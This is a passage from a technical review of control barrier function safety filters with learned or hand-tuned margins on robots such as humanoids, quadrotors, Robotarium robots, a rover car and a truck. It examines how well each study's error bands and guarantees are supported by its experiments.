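The last column follows from the barrier condition. For a robot walking straight at an obstacle, ‖p‖ is 1, so the filter allows no forward speed once h falls to (φ + a)/α. The preferred filter thus became more permissive at each stage. For a given error in following velocity commands, the overrun that the theorem allows is proportional to 1/(φα), which was nearly five times as large on grass as in the laboratory. There may be good reasons for this, but the researchers did not show by measurement that the errors were smaller on grass. In the laboratory, a motion-capture system recorded the true positions of the robot and the obstacles, but the paper describes no such check outdoors.

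The margin is tuned, because the algorithm only organised the search and a person decided what was acceptable. A person can judge whether the robot hesitates too much or passes uncomfortably close to an obstacle, but not how much worse the camera error might be next time. *POLAR* (2022), which presents a software toolbox based on this and similar experiments, describes the approach as finding preferred behaviour while preserving safety guarantees. The original paper makes the weaker claim that it relaxes the requirements of a provably safe controller, and reports minor safety violations in simulation.

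### A humanoid filter with a hand-set term

TOCABI is a humanoid about 1.8 m tall that weighs about 100 kg. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, gave it a filter with a term like the A1's φ term and no learning. The filter adjusts the commanded joint velocities and requires

predicted dh/dt ≥ −αh + (1/ε)‖∇h‖²,

where ∇h measures how strongly each joint affects h. A smaller ε makes the filter stricter. To choose α and ε, Lee and colleagues followed a guideline from earlier work, which is to start both small and raise them until the robot performs well enough.

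In one test of the filter on the real robot, TOCABI balanced on one leg while the filter kept each hand within 62 cm of its shoulder. In another, an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset used the robot's hands to move paper cups past a box. With ε = 30, the operator steered the hand toward the box four times and h never fell below zero. With ε = 50, h fell below zero in all three attempts, and the spheres that represented the hand and the box overlapped by up to 8 cm. The sphere around the box was larger than the box, so any intrusion on the box itself would have been smaller than the overlap.

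Going from 30 to 50 cuts the added term by 40 percent, which was enough to turn four clean passes into three violations. A margin that looks acceptable may therefore be close to one that fails. The operator's movements varied between attempts, which could account for part of the difference. Lee and colleagues also knew that the robot weighed 102 kg on a scale but 96 kg in the filter's model, and they did not use this error to calculate ε.

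The simulated robot's links were 20 percent heavier than the model assumed. Without the extra term, the filter failed to prevent about half of the collisions, whatever the value of α. With ε = 10, it prevented all of them for α up to 30, but larger values of α made the commands jitter near the boundary, and collisions returned. A higher rate constant reduced the overrun in the wall example, but it did not make up for a missing margin on this simulated humanoid.

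*Layered Safety* (Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of term on a four-legged Unitree Go2 and recommends choosing the term's size in the same way. In tests with balls rolled at the robot, the barrier filter alone avoided 90 percent of single balls at 1 m/s but only 30 percent at 1.5 m/s. A version with a planner that looked ahead avoided all of them at both speeds. The researchers attribute the failures to the filter's inability to plan ahead and to a model that ignored the robot's speed limits. A larger margin might have made the robot react sooner but could not have raised its top speed.

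Neither study refitted a model or reported a series of margin adjustments, so both serve here as comparisons rather than tests of learned filters.

### Learned margins on legged robots since 2025

Other recent trials did use data to set the margin. Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, developed filters that can use a set of recorded disturbances. At each step, the filter looks for a command that keeps h from falling too fast with probability at least 1 − δ. The chance of staying safe for H steps is then at least (1 − δ)^H, so guaranteeing a 95 percent chance over 100 steps requires δ of about 0.0005, or one failure in 2,000 steps. With recorded disturbances, the guarantee holds only with a certain confidence, because the sample may not be representative. The theory also assumes that disturbances follow the same distribution at every time and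 place, which is doubtful for a robot whose feet may slip on one part of a surface and grip on another.

The researchers tested the approach with a Go2 on a slippery, slanted ramp, and four of five runs succeeded. Five runs are too few to check a probability precisely, because four successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 28 and 99 percent.

Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, trained a neural network to output the margin. Its inputs are the robot's estimated state and a limit on the error in that estimate. They first trained the network to reproduce a worst-case margin, then fine-tuned it on simulated runs with penalties for violations, changes to the desired command and large margins. This let the margin shrink where the simulated robot had room to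 spare. The penalty weights set the balance between safety and performance, which the A1's user had judged by eye.

With an ordinary barrier filter, a real Go2 hit an obstacle because of errors in its position estimate, but with the learned filter it got through the obstacle field. Commands from the worst-case method used to train the network can be checked against a proof, but the network's margin has no formal guarantee. Someone also has to supply the limit on estimation error. *SHIELD* (2025) used learned dynamics in a filter for a Unitree G1 humanoid.

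## Error bands from Gaussian processes on quadrotors and small ground robots

Researchers used Gaussian processes to set margins from data several years before the recent legged-robot trials. Unlike the networks on the Segway and AMBER-3M, a Gaussian process also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, which is small near recorded states and large far from them. A filter that uses this uncertainty as its margin is conservative in unfamiliar states and less so once it has data there.

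### From measurements to a margin

The engineer first chooses a kernel k(x, x′), which specifies how similar the residual should be at two states x and x′. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²),

where s is the typical size of the residual and the length scale ℓ is the distance over which it changes noticeably. Suppose the robot has measured the residual at N states, with noise of variance σₙ². Let y be the list of measurements, K the table of kernel values between every pair of measured states, and k* the list of kernel values between a new state x and each measured one. The mean m(x) and the spread σ(x) at the new state are then

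m(x) = k*ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k*ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹k*.

The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The variance σ² starts at s² and falls as measurements accumulate nearby. The variance formula does not include the measured values y, so a surprising measurement does not widen the band unless the engineer refits s and ℓ.

The wall robot measured a push of 0.1 m/s at 70 cm from the wall. With s = 0.2 m/s, a length scale of ℓ = 0.5 m and negligible noise, the predicted push at 20 cm is 0.06 m/s, with a spread of 0.16 m/s. A filter with a margin of twice the spread allows for a push of up to 0.38 m/s, so it limits the robot to 0.02 m/s. With ℓ = 2 m, the same measurement gives a prediction of 0.10 m/s and a spread of 0.05 m/s, and the filter lets the robot drive at 0.2 m/s. If the true push at 20 cm is 0.3 m/s, only the band for ℓ = 0.5 m contains it, but a single measurement cannot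 show which length scale is right.

Wang, Theodorou and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safe Learning of Quadrotor Dynamics Using Barrier Certificates*, applied this idea to a quadrotor. They treated the residual in the equations of motion as an unknown function d(x) and fitted a separate Gaussian process to each of its components. Their filter requires

predicted dh/dt − k_δ |∂h/∂x| σ(x) ≥ −γh,

where the prediction includes the learned mean, |∂h/∂x| measures how strongly an error in each component affects h, and k_δ is the multiplier. They suggest k_δ = 2 for 95.5 percent confidence and k_δ = 3 for 99.7 percent.

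### A growing safe region, in simulation

Wang and colleagues (2018) tested the method only on a simulated quadrotor. The quadrotor starts with a small, conservative safe region. The algorithm picks the state in that region where σ is largest, and a controller flies the quadrotor there with the filter running. The quadrotor measures the residual, the algorithm updates the Gaussian processes, and a second calculation enlarges the region as far as the robust condition allows. The cycle repeats until the region stops growing. Measurements are more useful at the most uncertain state because the wide error band there limits the region's growth.

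Wang and colleagues enlarge the region by checking the condition on a grid, because the algorithm can't check infinitely many states. If neighbouring grid points are τ apart, the condition must hold at each one with a margin of (L₁ + γL₂)τ, where L₁ and L₂ limit how fast dh/dt and h can change from state to state. A larger margin at a point guarantees the condition over a larger neighbourhood, so the algorithm can check few points in the middle of the region and many near its edge.

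The simulated quadrotor was 1.4 times as heavy as its model, and a constant wind pushed it with an acceleration of 0.1 g. It had to stay within an ellipsoid extending 60 cm above and below the centre and 40 cm to each side. The barrier function also limited speed. With the quadrotor at the centre and not moving sideways, it reduces to

h = 1 − μż²,

where ż is the vertical speed, so the highest permitted speed is 1/√μ. Learning lowered μ from 6.3 to 0.6, which raised that speed from about 0.40 to 1.29 m/s. The permitted positions stayed the same. The quadrotor never left its safe region during learning.

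The mass error does not quite fit the method, because d(x) depends only on the state. Hover thrust gives the real quadrotor an upward acceleration of 1 g before gravity is subtracted, but it would give the lighter model 1.4 g, an error of 0.4 g. With the motors off, the mass difference causes no error. A Gaussian process that does not receive the thrust as an input cannot predict both errors for the same state, so, like the AMBER-3M network, its predictions can be wrong when the filter changes the command.

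The choice of inputs also mattered in a separate tracking test, where the researchers sent the simulated quadrotor into places it had not visited. The learned model worked much better when they removed position from its inputs. Neither the wind nor the extra mass depended on position, so a model without it could apply its measurements everywhere. With a real robot, an engineer would not know in advance whether the disturbances depend on position.

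### What a multiplier of 2 covers

The 95.5 percent figure applies to one state, chosen in advance, when the kernel and noise level are correct, but safety requires the band to hold at every state the robot visits. At a single state, about 2.3 percent of errors exceed two standard deviations in the dangerous direction. If a flight passes through 50 places far enough apart for their errors to be unrelated, the chance of at least one such error is about 68 percent. Widening the band to three standard deviations lowers that chance to about 6.5 percent. The actual number of unrelated places depends on the length scale, which the engineer also has to guess.

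Wang and colleagues skip this step in their theorem. They state that the barrier condition holds at all states with probability 1 − δ, but they use a band that holds with that probability at each state separately. Their grid argument extends the condition from the grid points to the states between them, but only if the band holds at all the grid points at once.

A uniform error bound covers every state together. Gutierrez and Hoagg (2025), in *Control Barrier Functions With Real-Time Gaussian Process Modeling*, use one from earlier work. If w is the true residual, then for every x

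|w(x) − m(x)| ≤ √(b² − yᵀ(K + ρ²I)⁻¹y + N) · σ(x).

Here ρ is a limit on the measurement noise and replaces σₙ in the formulas for m and σ. The constant b is a limit on the residual's norm, which measures its size and roughness under the chosen kernel. The square root serves as the multiplier. In their examples, Gutierrez and Hoagg use b = 100 and N = 100, so the multiplier can be as high as √10,100, or about 100, instead of 2.

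Probabilistic versions can be just as demanding. Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Adaptive Safety-Critical Control with Gaussian Processes in High-Order Uncertain Models*, cite a multiplier of the form

β = √(2B + 300κ ln³((N + 1)/δ)),

where B depends on the function's norm, κ measures how much the data could reveal about the function, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With 200 measurements, δ = 0.05 and κ = 1, the second term alone makes β about 414. A filter with that multiplier would need a very small σ before it let the robot do anything useful.

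The noise level is the easiest constant in these bounds to establish. An engineer can repeat a motion and see how much the measurements vary, although a strict limit on the noise is harder to justify than its typical size. The kernel is a modelling choice. Data can favour one length scale over another, but only for the parts of the state space that the robot has visited. The norm limit b cannot be measured directly, which is the difficulty Fiedler and colleagues raised.

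The norm can be infinite even for an ordinary residual. *Barrier-Certified Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Brushbot Navigation* (Ohnishi, Wang and colleagues, 2018) cites a theorem that no nonzero polynomial, not even a constant, has a finite norm under a Gaussian kernel. A steady wind therefore has no valid b under that kernel. A Gaussian process can still approximate the wind closely, but the error bound no longer applies. An engineer who expects a steady push can solve the problem by adding a constant term to the kernel.

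A Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the residual can change, is easier to relate to physics because an engineer might derive one from known ranges of mass, drag and motor strength. Wang and colleagues' grid check needs two such constants, L₁ and L₂. L₂ follows from the formula for h, but L₁ depends on the unknown residual, so measurements alone cannot confirm it. Until someone justifies the constants for a particular robot, even a bound from a uniform formula rests on assumptions.

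### A brushbot with a learned model and no band

Ohnishi and colleagues tested a learned barrier filter on a brushbot, a small robot that moves by vibrating two brushes with motors. Its motion depends on the floor and the condition of the brushes, so it can change during a run. The researchers had no simulator for the robot. They ran the test at the Robotarium, a robot laboratory at Georgia Tech that researchers can use remotely.

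The robot began with no recorded data. For 300 seconds it tried random commands while the filter tried to keep it in a square 2.4 m across. A motion-capture system measured its position and heading every 0.3 seconds, giving 1,000 steps of data. After each step, an algorithm called a kernel adaptive filter corrected the model to fit the latest measurements. Like a Gaussian process, it builds its estimate from kernels, but it has no σ and therefore no multiplier. The safety filter instead required

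h(next) − h(now) ≥ −0.1·h(now) + ρ₁,

where h(next) is the model's prediction and ρ₁ is a constant margin. The researchers list their parameter settings but give no value for ρ₁, so a reader cannot tell how large the margin was, or whether the robot had one.

The robot stayed in the square most of the time. The recorded barrier functions show some violations, but Ohnishi and colleagues report that the robot returned before any of them became large. Because the brushbot can only move forward, each barrier function also took its heading into account, so a robot heading straight for an edge was in violation from 31 cm away, while still inside the square. Some violations may also have been intentional, because the software was designed to ignore the barrier condition and turn the robot inward when it got stuck.

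The researchers did not model the motion with a Gaussian process because it can adapt slowly when the robot changes. In a simulation, they let a quadrotor learn for 1,000 steps and then made its thrust five times as effective. The quadrotor returned to the permitted heights with the adaptive algorithm, but approached them slowly with a Gaussian process. An ordinary Gaussian process assumes that the residual is one fixed function, so old measurements still influence its predictions after the robot has changed. The spread σ also stays small near those measurements, even though they no longer describe the robot.

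Their theorem therefore guarantees less than the one for Gaussian processes. Under certain conditions, it guarantees that the robot returns to safety after a sudden change, but not that it always stays safe. One condition is that ρ₁ bounds the prediction error that remains once the model fits the latest data, and nobody verified this condition for the brushbot.

### Seven robots crossing a circle

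Emam, Glotfelter and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Robust Barrier Functions for Safe, Long-Term Operation*, used Gaussian-process error bands on small two-wheeled robots, also at the Robotarium. They represented each robot as a circle 12 cm in diameter. For each pair of robots, h was the squared distance between their centres minus the squared diameter, so a negative h meant that the two circles had collided.

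Earlier data had shown that the model error grew with the command. Emam and colleagues therefore learned errors in how the motors act, the a(x)ᵀu part of the residual, which Wang and colleagues' method leaves out. Three Gaussian processes estimated the errors in turning and in forward motion along each of the floor's two axes, and the error bands used a multiplier of 2. Because these errors multiply the command, the worst case depends on the command. The filter therefore checks every combination of extreme errors, which gives 16 conditions for each pair of robots, or 336 for the 21 pairs among seven robots. The computer still solved the quadratic program 220 times per second on average.

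This choice also guarantees that a safe command exists. In this model, a robot that receives no command stays still whatever the errors, so stopping always satisfies the condition. On other robots, a wide error band can leave the filter with no acceptable command.

In the first trial, the robots learned while driving. They started with a wide fixed error band, switched to the Gaussian processes after 50 measurements, and updated them every 50 measurements after that. Like Wang and colleagues' simulated quadrotor, they went wherever the uncertainty was greatest. The researchers added an artificial error that varied from place to place by reducing the robots' commands by 20 percent in one quarter of the arena. There were no violations. At the two corners the researchers plotted, the artificial error lay inside the learned bands.

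A 20 percent slowdown is a fairly gentle test of collision avoidance, because two robots approaching each other in the slow area close the gap more slowly than the filter expects. The slowdown is dangerous mainly when one robot has to move away from another and does so too slowly. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that the method can learn an error that varies across the floor than that it can handle a dangerous error.

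In the second, harder trial, seven robots started in a circle and repeatedly drove to the opposite side, so their paths all crossed near the centre. The researchers fitted the Gaussian processes beforehand, then ran the robots for 30 minutes with the robust filter and 30 minutes with an ordinary one.

| | Ordinary filter | Robust filter |
|---|---|---|
| Crossings completed in 30 minutes | 82 | 42 |
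| Violations | Repeated, the first after five crossings | None |
| Mean squared change to the command | 12.18 | 19.08 |

The robust filter's lower number of crossings does not explain its clean record, because the ordinary filter failed after only five. However, the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the error band, because the robust filter also had a learned correction and the ordinary filter had neither. A third run with the correction alone would have separated the two effects.

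The robots made about half as many crossings with the error band, though Emam and colleagues attribute much of the difference to three unusually slow ones, probably caused by network delays. They also list delays among the causes of the ordinary filter's collisions. Delays depend on network traffic, not on a robot's position or heading, so a Gaussian process that takes only the robot's state as input cannot predict them. The band may cover some of their effect, but only for delays no longer than those in the training data.

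The clean record also cannot confirm the 95.5 percent figure. Six learned bands affect each pair of robots. If their errors were independent, all six bands would hold at a given moment only about 76 percent of the time. But the filter assumes the worst combination of errors within the six bands, which rarely occurs, so one error can exceed its band without causing a collision. This makes the filter more cautious than the multiplier suggests, but nobody calculated by how much. If the 42 crossings were independent and equally risky, the clean record would still be consistent with a violation in as many as 7 percent of crossings.

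### A quadrotor that checked its model in flight

All of these bands can fail when conditions change, and the filters described so far could not detect these failures. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) added a check for them to a related type of filter and tested it on a real quadrotor.

Their filter uses reachability analysis, which treats safety as a game. The controller tries to keep the robot safe while an opponent chooses the worst disturbance within the learned band. A computer then calculates a function V of the state, which is zero or positive wherever the controller can keep the robot safe despite that disturbance. V serves as h, in place of a function chosen by a designer. The amount of computation grows steeply as the state gains variables, so the researchers modelled the quadrotor as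 a point mass.

The filter does not change the proposed command while V is positive, and replaces it with the safest available command when V reaches zero. A barrier filter would instead make the smallest sufficient change. Fisac and colleagues note that a smaller change would work in principle, but they prefer the safest command because it leaves more room for errors in the model.

The error band came from a Gaussian process fitted to the measured residual, and a chosen confidence level set the band's width. Between updates of the Gaussian process, the software compared new measurements with the band. If the measured disturbance came too close to the band's edge, the filter could intervene early, while V was still positive.

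Early intervention helps because the robot may be able to stay safe in a smaller region even if the error band is wrong near the outer boundary. Fisac and colleagues prove that if the band holds at every state where V equals some α ≥ 0, the safest command can keep the robot in the region where V is at least α.

They also calculate how long a band that holds now will continue to hold:

Δt = (distance from the disturbance to the band's edge) / ((L_d + L_D)·C),

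where L_d and L_D limit how fast the disturbance and the band change from place to place, and C is the robot's top speed through the state space. Suppose the wall robot's push is 0.05 m/s inside the band, both limits are 0.1 m/s per metre, and the robot moves at no more than 0.5 m/s. The band then holds for at least another half second. L_d, like L₁, depends on the unknown residual.

In the experiment, a Hummingbird quadrotor learned by trial and error, without crashing, to follow a vertical path close to the ground. The researchers then switched on a fan, which created a disturbance new to the quadrotor. The online check kept the quadrotor away from the region where its model had become unreliable, whereas the robust filter without the check did not stop it from hitting the ground.

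*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), an overview of the field, describes the same comparison as one with and without online learning. Fisac and colleagues more specifically credit the check, and the difference matters for interpreting the result. A better model would need new measurements from inside the fan's airflow, close to the ground. The check only had to establish that the old model was wrong, and the quadrotor could then retreat before it had a new one. The failure without the check also shows that an error band learned in still air can reveal little about a fan. The margin was estimated in both cases, and the check reduced the harm when the estimate failed.

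### Bands that update in real time

The computation an ordinary Gaussian process needs grows with the cube of the number of measurements, which limits how much a robot can learn while moving. Two recent methods keep the amount of data fixed. Zhang and colleagues tested theirs on hardware, while Gutierrez and Hoagg tested theirs only in simulation.

Zhang and colleagues used a seven-joint Franka robot arm. Their method estimates the residual in the barrier condition as a single number, as Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues did on AMBER-3M, but it also accounts for the command and adds an error band. It replaces the oldest measurements with new ones and gives recent measurements more weight. The method started with 200 recorded measurements and no nominal model of the arm's motion, so the Gaussian process had to learn the entire model-dependent part of the condition.

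The real arm avoided stationary and moving obstacles, and its hand stayed at least 7 cm from the edge of the unsafe area. A filter with known parameters let it pass closer. Zhang and colleagues report no violations on the arm, but they give neither the number of trials nor the value of β. To protect the arm and the people nearby, they did not test methods on it that had failed in simulation. The evidence that the new method outperforms other learning methods therefore comes from simulation, where a competing method led to frequent collisions.

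The theorem behind their multiplier also does not quite apply to the filter. It assumes an exact Gaussian process that learns one fixed function, but the filter uses an approximation that discards data because the function may change. Even with the full value of β, the stated probability would need a new proof.

Gutierrez and Hoagg simulated a pendulum and a two-wheeled robot on a slope. Their method keeps 100 measurements, half for accuracy near the robot's current state and half for the rest of the state space. Before learning, the uniform bound on the wheeled robot's unexplained forward acceleration was about 1,000 m/s², or 100 times gravity. With the bound fixed at that value, the filter intervened constantly and the robot did not reach its goals. The robot reached them when they used new data to shrink the bound, and the true error stayed within the bound throughout. They could check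 the error only because they had written the simulated robot's equations. They did not derive the norm limit of 100 from those equations.

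## Vehicles: Bayesian learning at speed and a truck with a tuned margin

Gaussian processes slow down as data accumulates, and a fast vehicle on rough ground collects data quickly. In *Bayesian Learning-Based Adaptive Control for Safety Critical Systems* (2019; conference version 2020), Fan, Nguyen and colleagues designed a barrier filter that can use a neural network instead, as long as the network outputs an uncertainty with each prediction. They had Mars rovers in mind. Opportunity and Curiosity had averaged about 3 km a year, while a planned sample-return mission might have to cover 10 km in 99 Martian days.

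### How the learned mean and uncertainty enter the filter

The learned model estimates the residual in the car's acceleration as a mean m(x) and a spread σ(x). The controller subtracts the mean from the commanded acceleration. For example, if the learned model predicts a residual of 2 m/s² to the right, the controller commands an extra 2 m/s² to the left. If the prediction is accurate, the two cancel and the car moves as the nominal model predicts.

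The spread goes into a quadratic program with two conditions. A control Lyapunov condition, like the one on the simulated Segway, makes the tracking error shrink, and a larger σ makes the program demand a faster decrease. The barrier condition keeps the car away from obstacles. Let h be the distance to an obstacle minus a safety radius. As on AMBER-3M, the filter works with a combination of h and its rate of change, H = γₚh + dh/dt, where γₚ is a positive constant. Fan and colleagues then limit how fast 1/H can grow. For one obstacle and the rate function they chose, the condition works out to

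predicted dH/dt ≥ −γH + σ²/H.

This is an ordinary barrier condition with a margin of σ²/H. The printed condition keeps the −m(x) term in the prediction but omits the residual that it cancels, which may be a misprint. With σ = 0.5, the margin is 0.25 m/s² when H is 1 m/s, 2.5 m/s² when H is 0.1 m/s, and 25 m/s² when H is 0.01 m/s. No ordinary car can brake at 25 m/s², which is more than twice the acceleration of gravity. *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (2021) notes the same problem with this type of barrier, which needs unlimited commands at the edge of the safe set.

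The program therefore has a slack variable for each condition. When a car cannot stop in time, slack in the barrier condition lets the solver slow it as much as possible and reduce the impact. The solver computes the slack at every step, but the designer sets the two penalty weights, and the paper gives neither their values nor a rule for choosing them. The filter uses σ without a separate multiplier, whereas the Gaussian-process filters on the Robotarium robots doubled it.

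According to a theorem in the paper, the car stays safe with probability 1 if the barrier condition holds without slack. The proof assumes that σ captures all the error left after learning and treats that error as noise around zero. A wrong mean acts more like a steady push. The margin grows as H falls and can offset this push, but only if σ is large enough. With σ = 0.5, the margin covers a steady error of 1 m/s² once H falls to 0.25 m/s. If the network is overconfident and σ is 0.1, the margin does not cover the same error until H falls to 0.01 m/s, when the car has almost no room left.

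Fan and colleagues did not check σ against the true error before driving, so their margin is an estimate. They also trained their models as if successive measurements were independent, which they acknowledge is not a faithful approximation. The theorem relies on earlier work about random systems. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (2023) later gave a counterexample to a probability-1 theorem for barriers that use h directly. It left open whether the original proof technique works for barriers that use 1/h, the type used on the car.

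Finally, the method assumes that the designer knows exactly how steering and throttle affect the car. Wheel slip on sand changes that relationship, and the resulting error depends on the command.

### Three learned models in simulation

In the first simulation, Fan and colleagues gave a car a disturbance that grew with speed. When the car was moving at 2 m/s, the disturbance pushed it to the right at 2.1 m/s² and slowed it at about 1 m/s². They placed obstacles on the planned path. A barrier filter with the uncorrected model violated the limits, as did two controllers without a barrier. A filter with a fixed, large uncertainty stayed safe but followed the path poorly. The learned filter stayed safe and followed the path well. For the first ten seconds, before the network had enough data, the researchers set σ to 1.0 by hand.

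They then compared three learned models in a more detailed simulator:

- a Gaussian process
- a neural network with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and can be used to estimate uncertainty
- ALPaCA, a neural network whose last layer is a Bayesian regression that adapts to the 20 most recent measurements

The software retrained each model after every 40 new measurements. The inputs included the car's roll and pitch and its previous command, which could help a model learn errors that depend on the command.

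| Model | Average position error, first minute | Average position error, second minute |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0.580 | 0.522 |
| Gaussian process | 0.399 | 0.097 |
| Network with dropout | 0.408 | 0.105 |
| ALPaCA | 0.390 | 0.110 |

All three models cut the error by about 80 percent in the second minute. The Gaussian process was slightly more accurate than the other two but became too slow with more than 500 measurements, or after about a dozen retrainings. The comparison covers only tracking, which depends mainly on the mean. The safety margin depends on σ, and a model can predict the mean well while badly underestimating its error.

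### A scale car on simulated Martian ground

For the hardware tests, the researchers used a one-fifth-scale radio-controlled car with a 48 cm wheelbase. They drove it over sand, gravel and rocks in the Mars Yard, a test site at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. A laser scanner detected obstacles and a stereo camera estimated the car's position.

In one test, the car followed figure-eights at 2 m/s. Learning reduced the mean tracking error from 1.42 to 0.80 (apparently in metres) and the largest error from 6.0 to 2.3. Even with learning, the largest error was nearly five times the car's wheelbase. A car that strays this far can encounter obstacles that its planned path avoids, so it still needs a barrier filter.

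The safety test was much more limited. The researchers put an obstacle on the planned path, and the filter created a barrier at every point where the laser detected something. The car slowed down and avoided the obstacle, even though its position estimate drifted. They show one such run and do not report h, the amount of slack, the number of runs or violations, the car's speed, or which of the three models it used.

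They also did not repeat the obstacle test without learning. A car with good brakes and a laser scanner might have stopped with the nominal model alone. The hardware results therefore support the learned mean, which improved tracking on rough ground, but barely test the margin.

### A truck that braked late

In *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022, published in a journal in 2023), Alan, Taylor and colleagues ran a barrier filter on a full-size truck, measured how far the truck's behavior departed from its model, and added a margin by hand. The filter had no learned model, but the experiment is included here because data from failed runs led the researchers to change the margin.

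The truck was a class-8 tractor (the heaviest category on US roads) without a trailer. A person steered while a computer controlled the speed. The truck had to follow a vehicle that braked hard to a stop. To make runs comparable, the researchers fed the computer the same recording of the leader's motion each time and calculated h from that recording.

The barrier function was the gap to the leader minus a minimum safe gap that depended on both vehicles' speeds. The minimum was 2 m at a standstill and 21.5 m with both vehicles at 16 m/s, where the cruise controller aimed for 25 m.

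The truck consistently violated the barrier, both with the cruise controller alone and with an ordinary barrier filter. The filter assumed that the truck would accelerate or brake exactly as commanded, but the truck responded late. Alan and colleagues found that commanded and measured acceleration differed by at most about 4 m/s². They thought a useful limit would be hard to derive from the mechanics of the engine and brakes, so they rounded the measured value up to δ = 4.5 m/s².

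They then used the tunable term that several of them had proposed in 2021:

predicted dh/dt ≥ −αh + p²/ε(h), with ε(h) = ε₀ exp(λh).

Here p measures how strongly the truck's acceleration affects h. The term adds |p|/ε(h) to the braking the filter requires. With ε₀ = 0.5, λ = 0.4 and both vehicles at 16 m/s, the extra braking is 3.2 m/s² at h = 0 and 0.8 m/s² at the 25 m gap. A larger λ makes it decrease faster with distance.

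The measured error did not determine ε₀ or λ. The researchers put it into the overrun formula from 2021 to get a floor on h:

h* = −ε(h*)δ²/(4α).

They chose ε₀ and λ by hand and ran the truck three times with each of nine pairs. The table orders the pairs by how much the truck's following distance exceeded 25 m before the leader braked.

| ε₀ | λ | Extra following distance (m) | Lowest measured h (m) | Calculated floor on h (m) |
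|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 25.43 | 22.09 | −40.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 6.19 | 2.99 | −151.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 4.70 | 0.35 | −4.38 |
| 4 | 0 | 4.69 | 1.02 | −202.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 4.34 | 0.78 | −7.01 |
| 5 | 0 | 3.54 | −0.45 | −253.13 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 3.07 | −0.86 | −7.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.22 | −1.27 | −3.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 2.22 | −1.03 | −5.64 |

Five pairs kept h above zero and four did not. The successful pairs made the truck follow at least 4.34 m farther back, while the others added at most 3.54 m. The robust term may therefore have worked largely by giving the truck more room before the emergency began. The three pairs with ε₀ = 0.8 support this explanation. They require the same extra braking at h = 0 and differ only in how quickly it fades with distance, yet their lowest values of h range from 22.09 m to −1.03 m. An ordinary filter with a 30 m following distance would have been a useful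 comparison, but the researchers did not report one.

The calculated floor was a poor guide to which settings would work. The pair with the highest floor, −3.80 m, had the worst violation. None of the floors ruled out a collision, because h at a standstill is the gap minus 2 m, so any floor below −2 m allows the vehicles to touch. Alan and colleagues present the fading term as a way to get a much stronger guarantee without following much farther behind. The calculated floors in the table support that claim, but even the stronger guarantee was too weak to explain why the truck stayed safe.

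The experiment shows that a tuned margin can fix a repeatable problem without a learned model. The researchers found a violation, measured its cause, and found settings that removed it while adding less than 5 m to the following distance. The result applies to one recorded braking event and one unloaded truck. With the setting they feature most, h came within 35 cm of zero, and results varied more between runs than with the ordinary filter. A trailer or a wet road could change the braking delay enough to use up that clearance.

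### Later tests on cars and car-like robots

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Bayesian Learning for Fail-Operational Control in Autonomous Driving*, applied Gaussian processes to a similar vehicle-following problem, but only in simulation. Their car started too close to the vehicle ahead or too far behind it and had to recover while the road resistance changed. Keeping only 20 measurements let the software update the model in about 5 milliseconds. The researchers set the uncertainty multiplier to 3 and the slack penalties to 10³⁰ and 10¹⁰ by hand. As in the Franka arm study, the theorem requires a far larger multiplier.

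*ORN-CBF* (2025) reports ten hardware runs per method on a car-like robot among randomly placed obstacles. The test falls outside the inclusion rule because the paper uses synthetic data to learn the barrier function itself and does not correct the robot's motion model. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* describes hardware runs with a learned barrier in which h briefly became negative. A physical safety margin prevented a collision while the filter brought h back above zero.

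*LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) corrected the motion model of a small race car as it drove. The software holds 10,000 versions of the car's equations of motion, each with different values for the stiffness and grip of the front and rear tyres. At every step it checks how well each version would have predicted the car's last few movements. It can then enforce the barrier condition for the best version alone or for every version whose error is within a tolerance η of the best.

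The tolerance η acts as a margin. Suppose the wall robot has candidate models with pushes of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 m/s, and recent data fits 0.1 best and 0.2 almost as well. With η = 0, the filter allows for a push of 0.1 m/s. If η is large enough to keep the 0.2 model too, the filter allows for 0.2 m/s, a margin of 0.1 m/s. A theorem guarantees safety if a safe command exists and at least one of the models the filter keeps predicts an effect on safety at least as bad as the real one. The controller has no way to determine the tolerance this requires, so AL-Sunni and colleagues chose η by experiment.

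On the car they set η to zero, so the controller had a learned correction but no margin. The barrier conditions were constraints inside a planner that looked 0.8 seconds ahead and chose the whole command. This differs from a normal filter, so the test is a borderline case under the inclusion rule.

The car completed six laps on slippery plastic tyres, sliding continually, and five laps on rubber tyres with some slipping. The same planner with a fixed model crashed in both tests. The researchers had fitted that model to data from rubber tyres, so a change of tyres cannot explain the crash on rubber. They attribute both crashes to the fixed model being too cautious, which made the car leave its intended path. An overly cautious model can therefore be dangerous as well as slow when a car is near the limit of its grip.

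The learned models predicted the car's motion much better than the fixed model, and their friction estimates settled during the runs. But AL-Sunni and colleagues do not report h for the car, so readers cannot tell from the completed laps whether it ever violated the barrier.

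## Learned error distributions on a quadrotor and a humanoid

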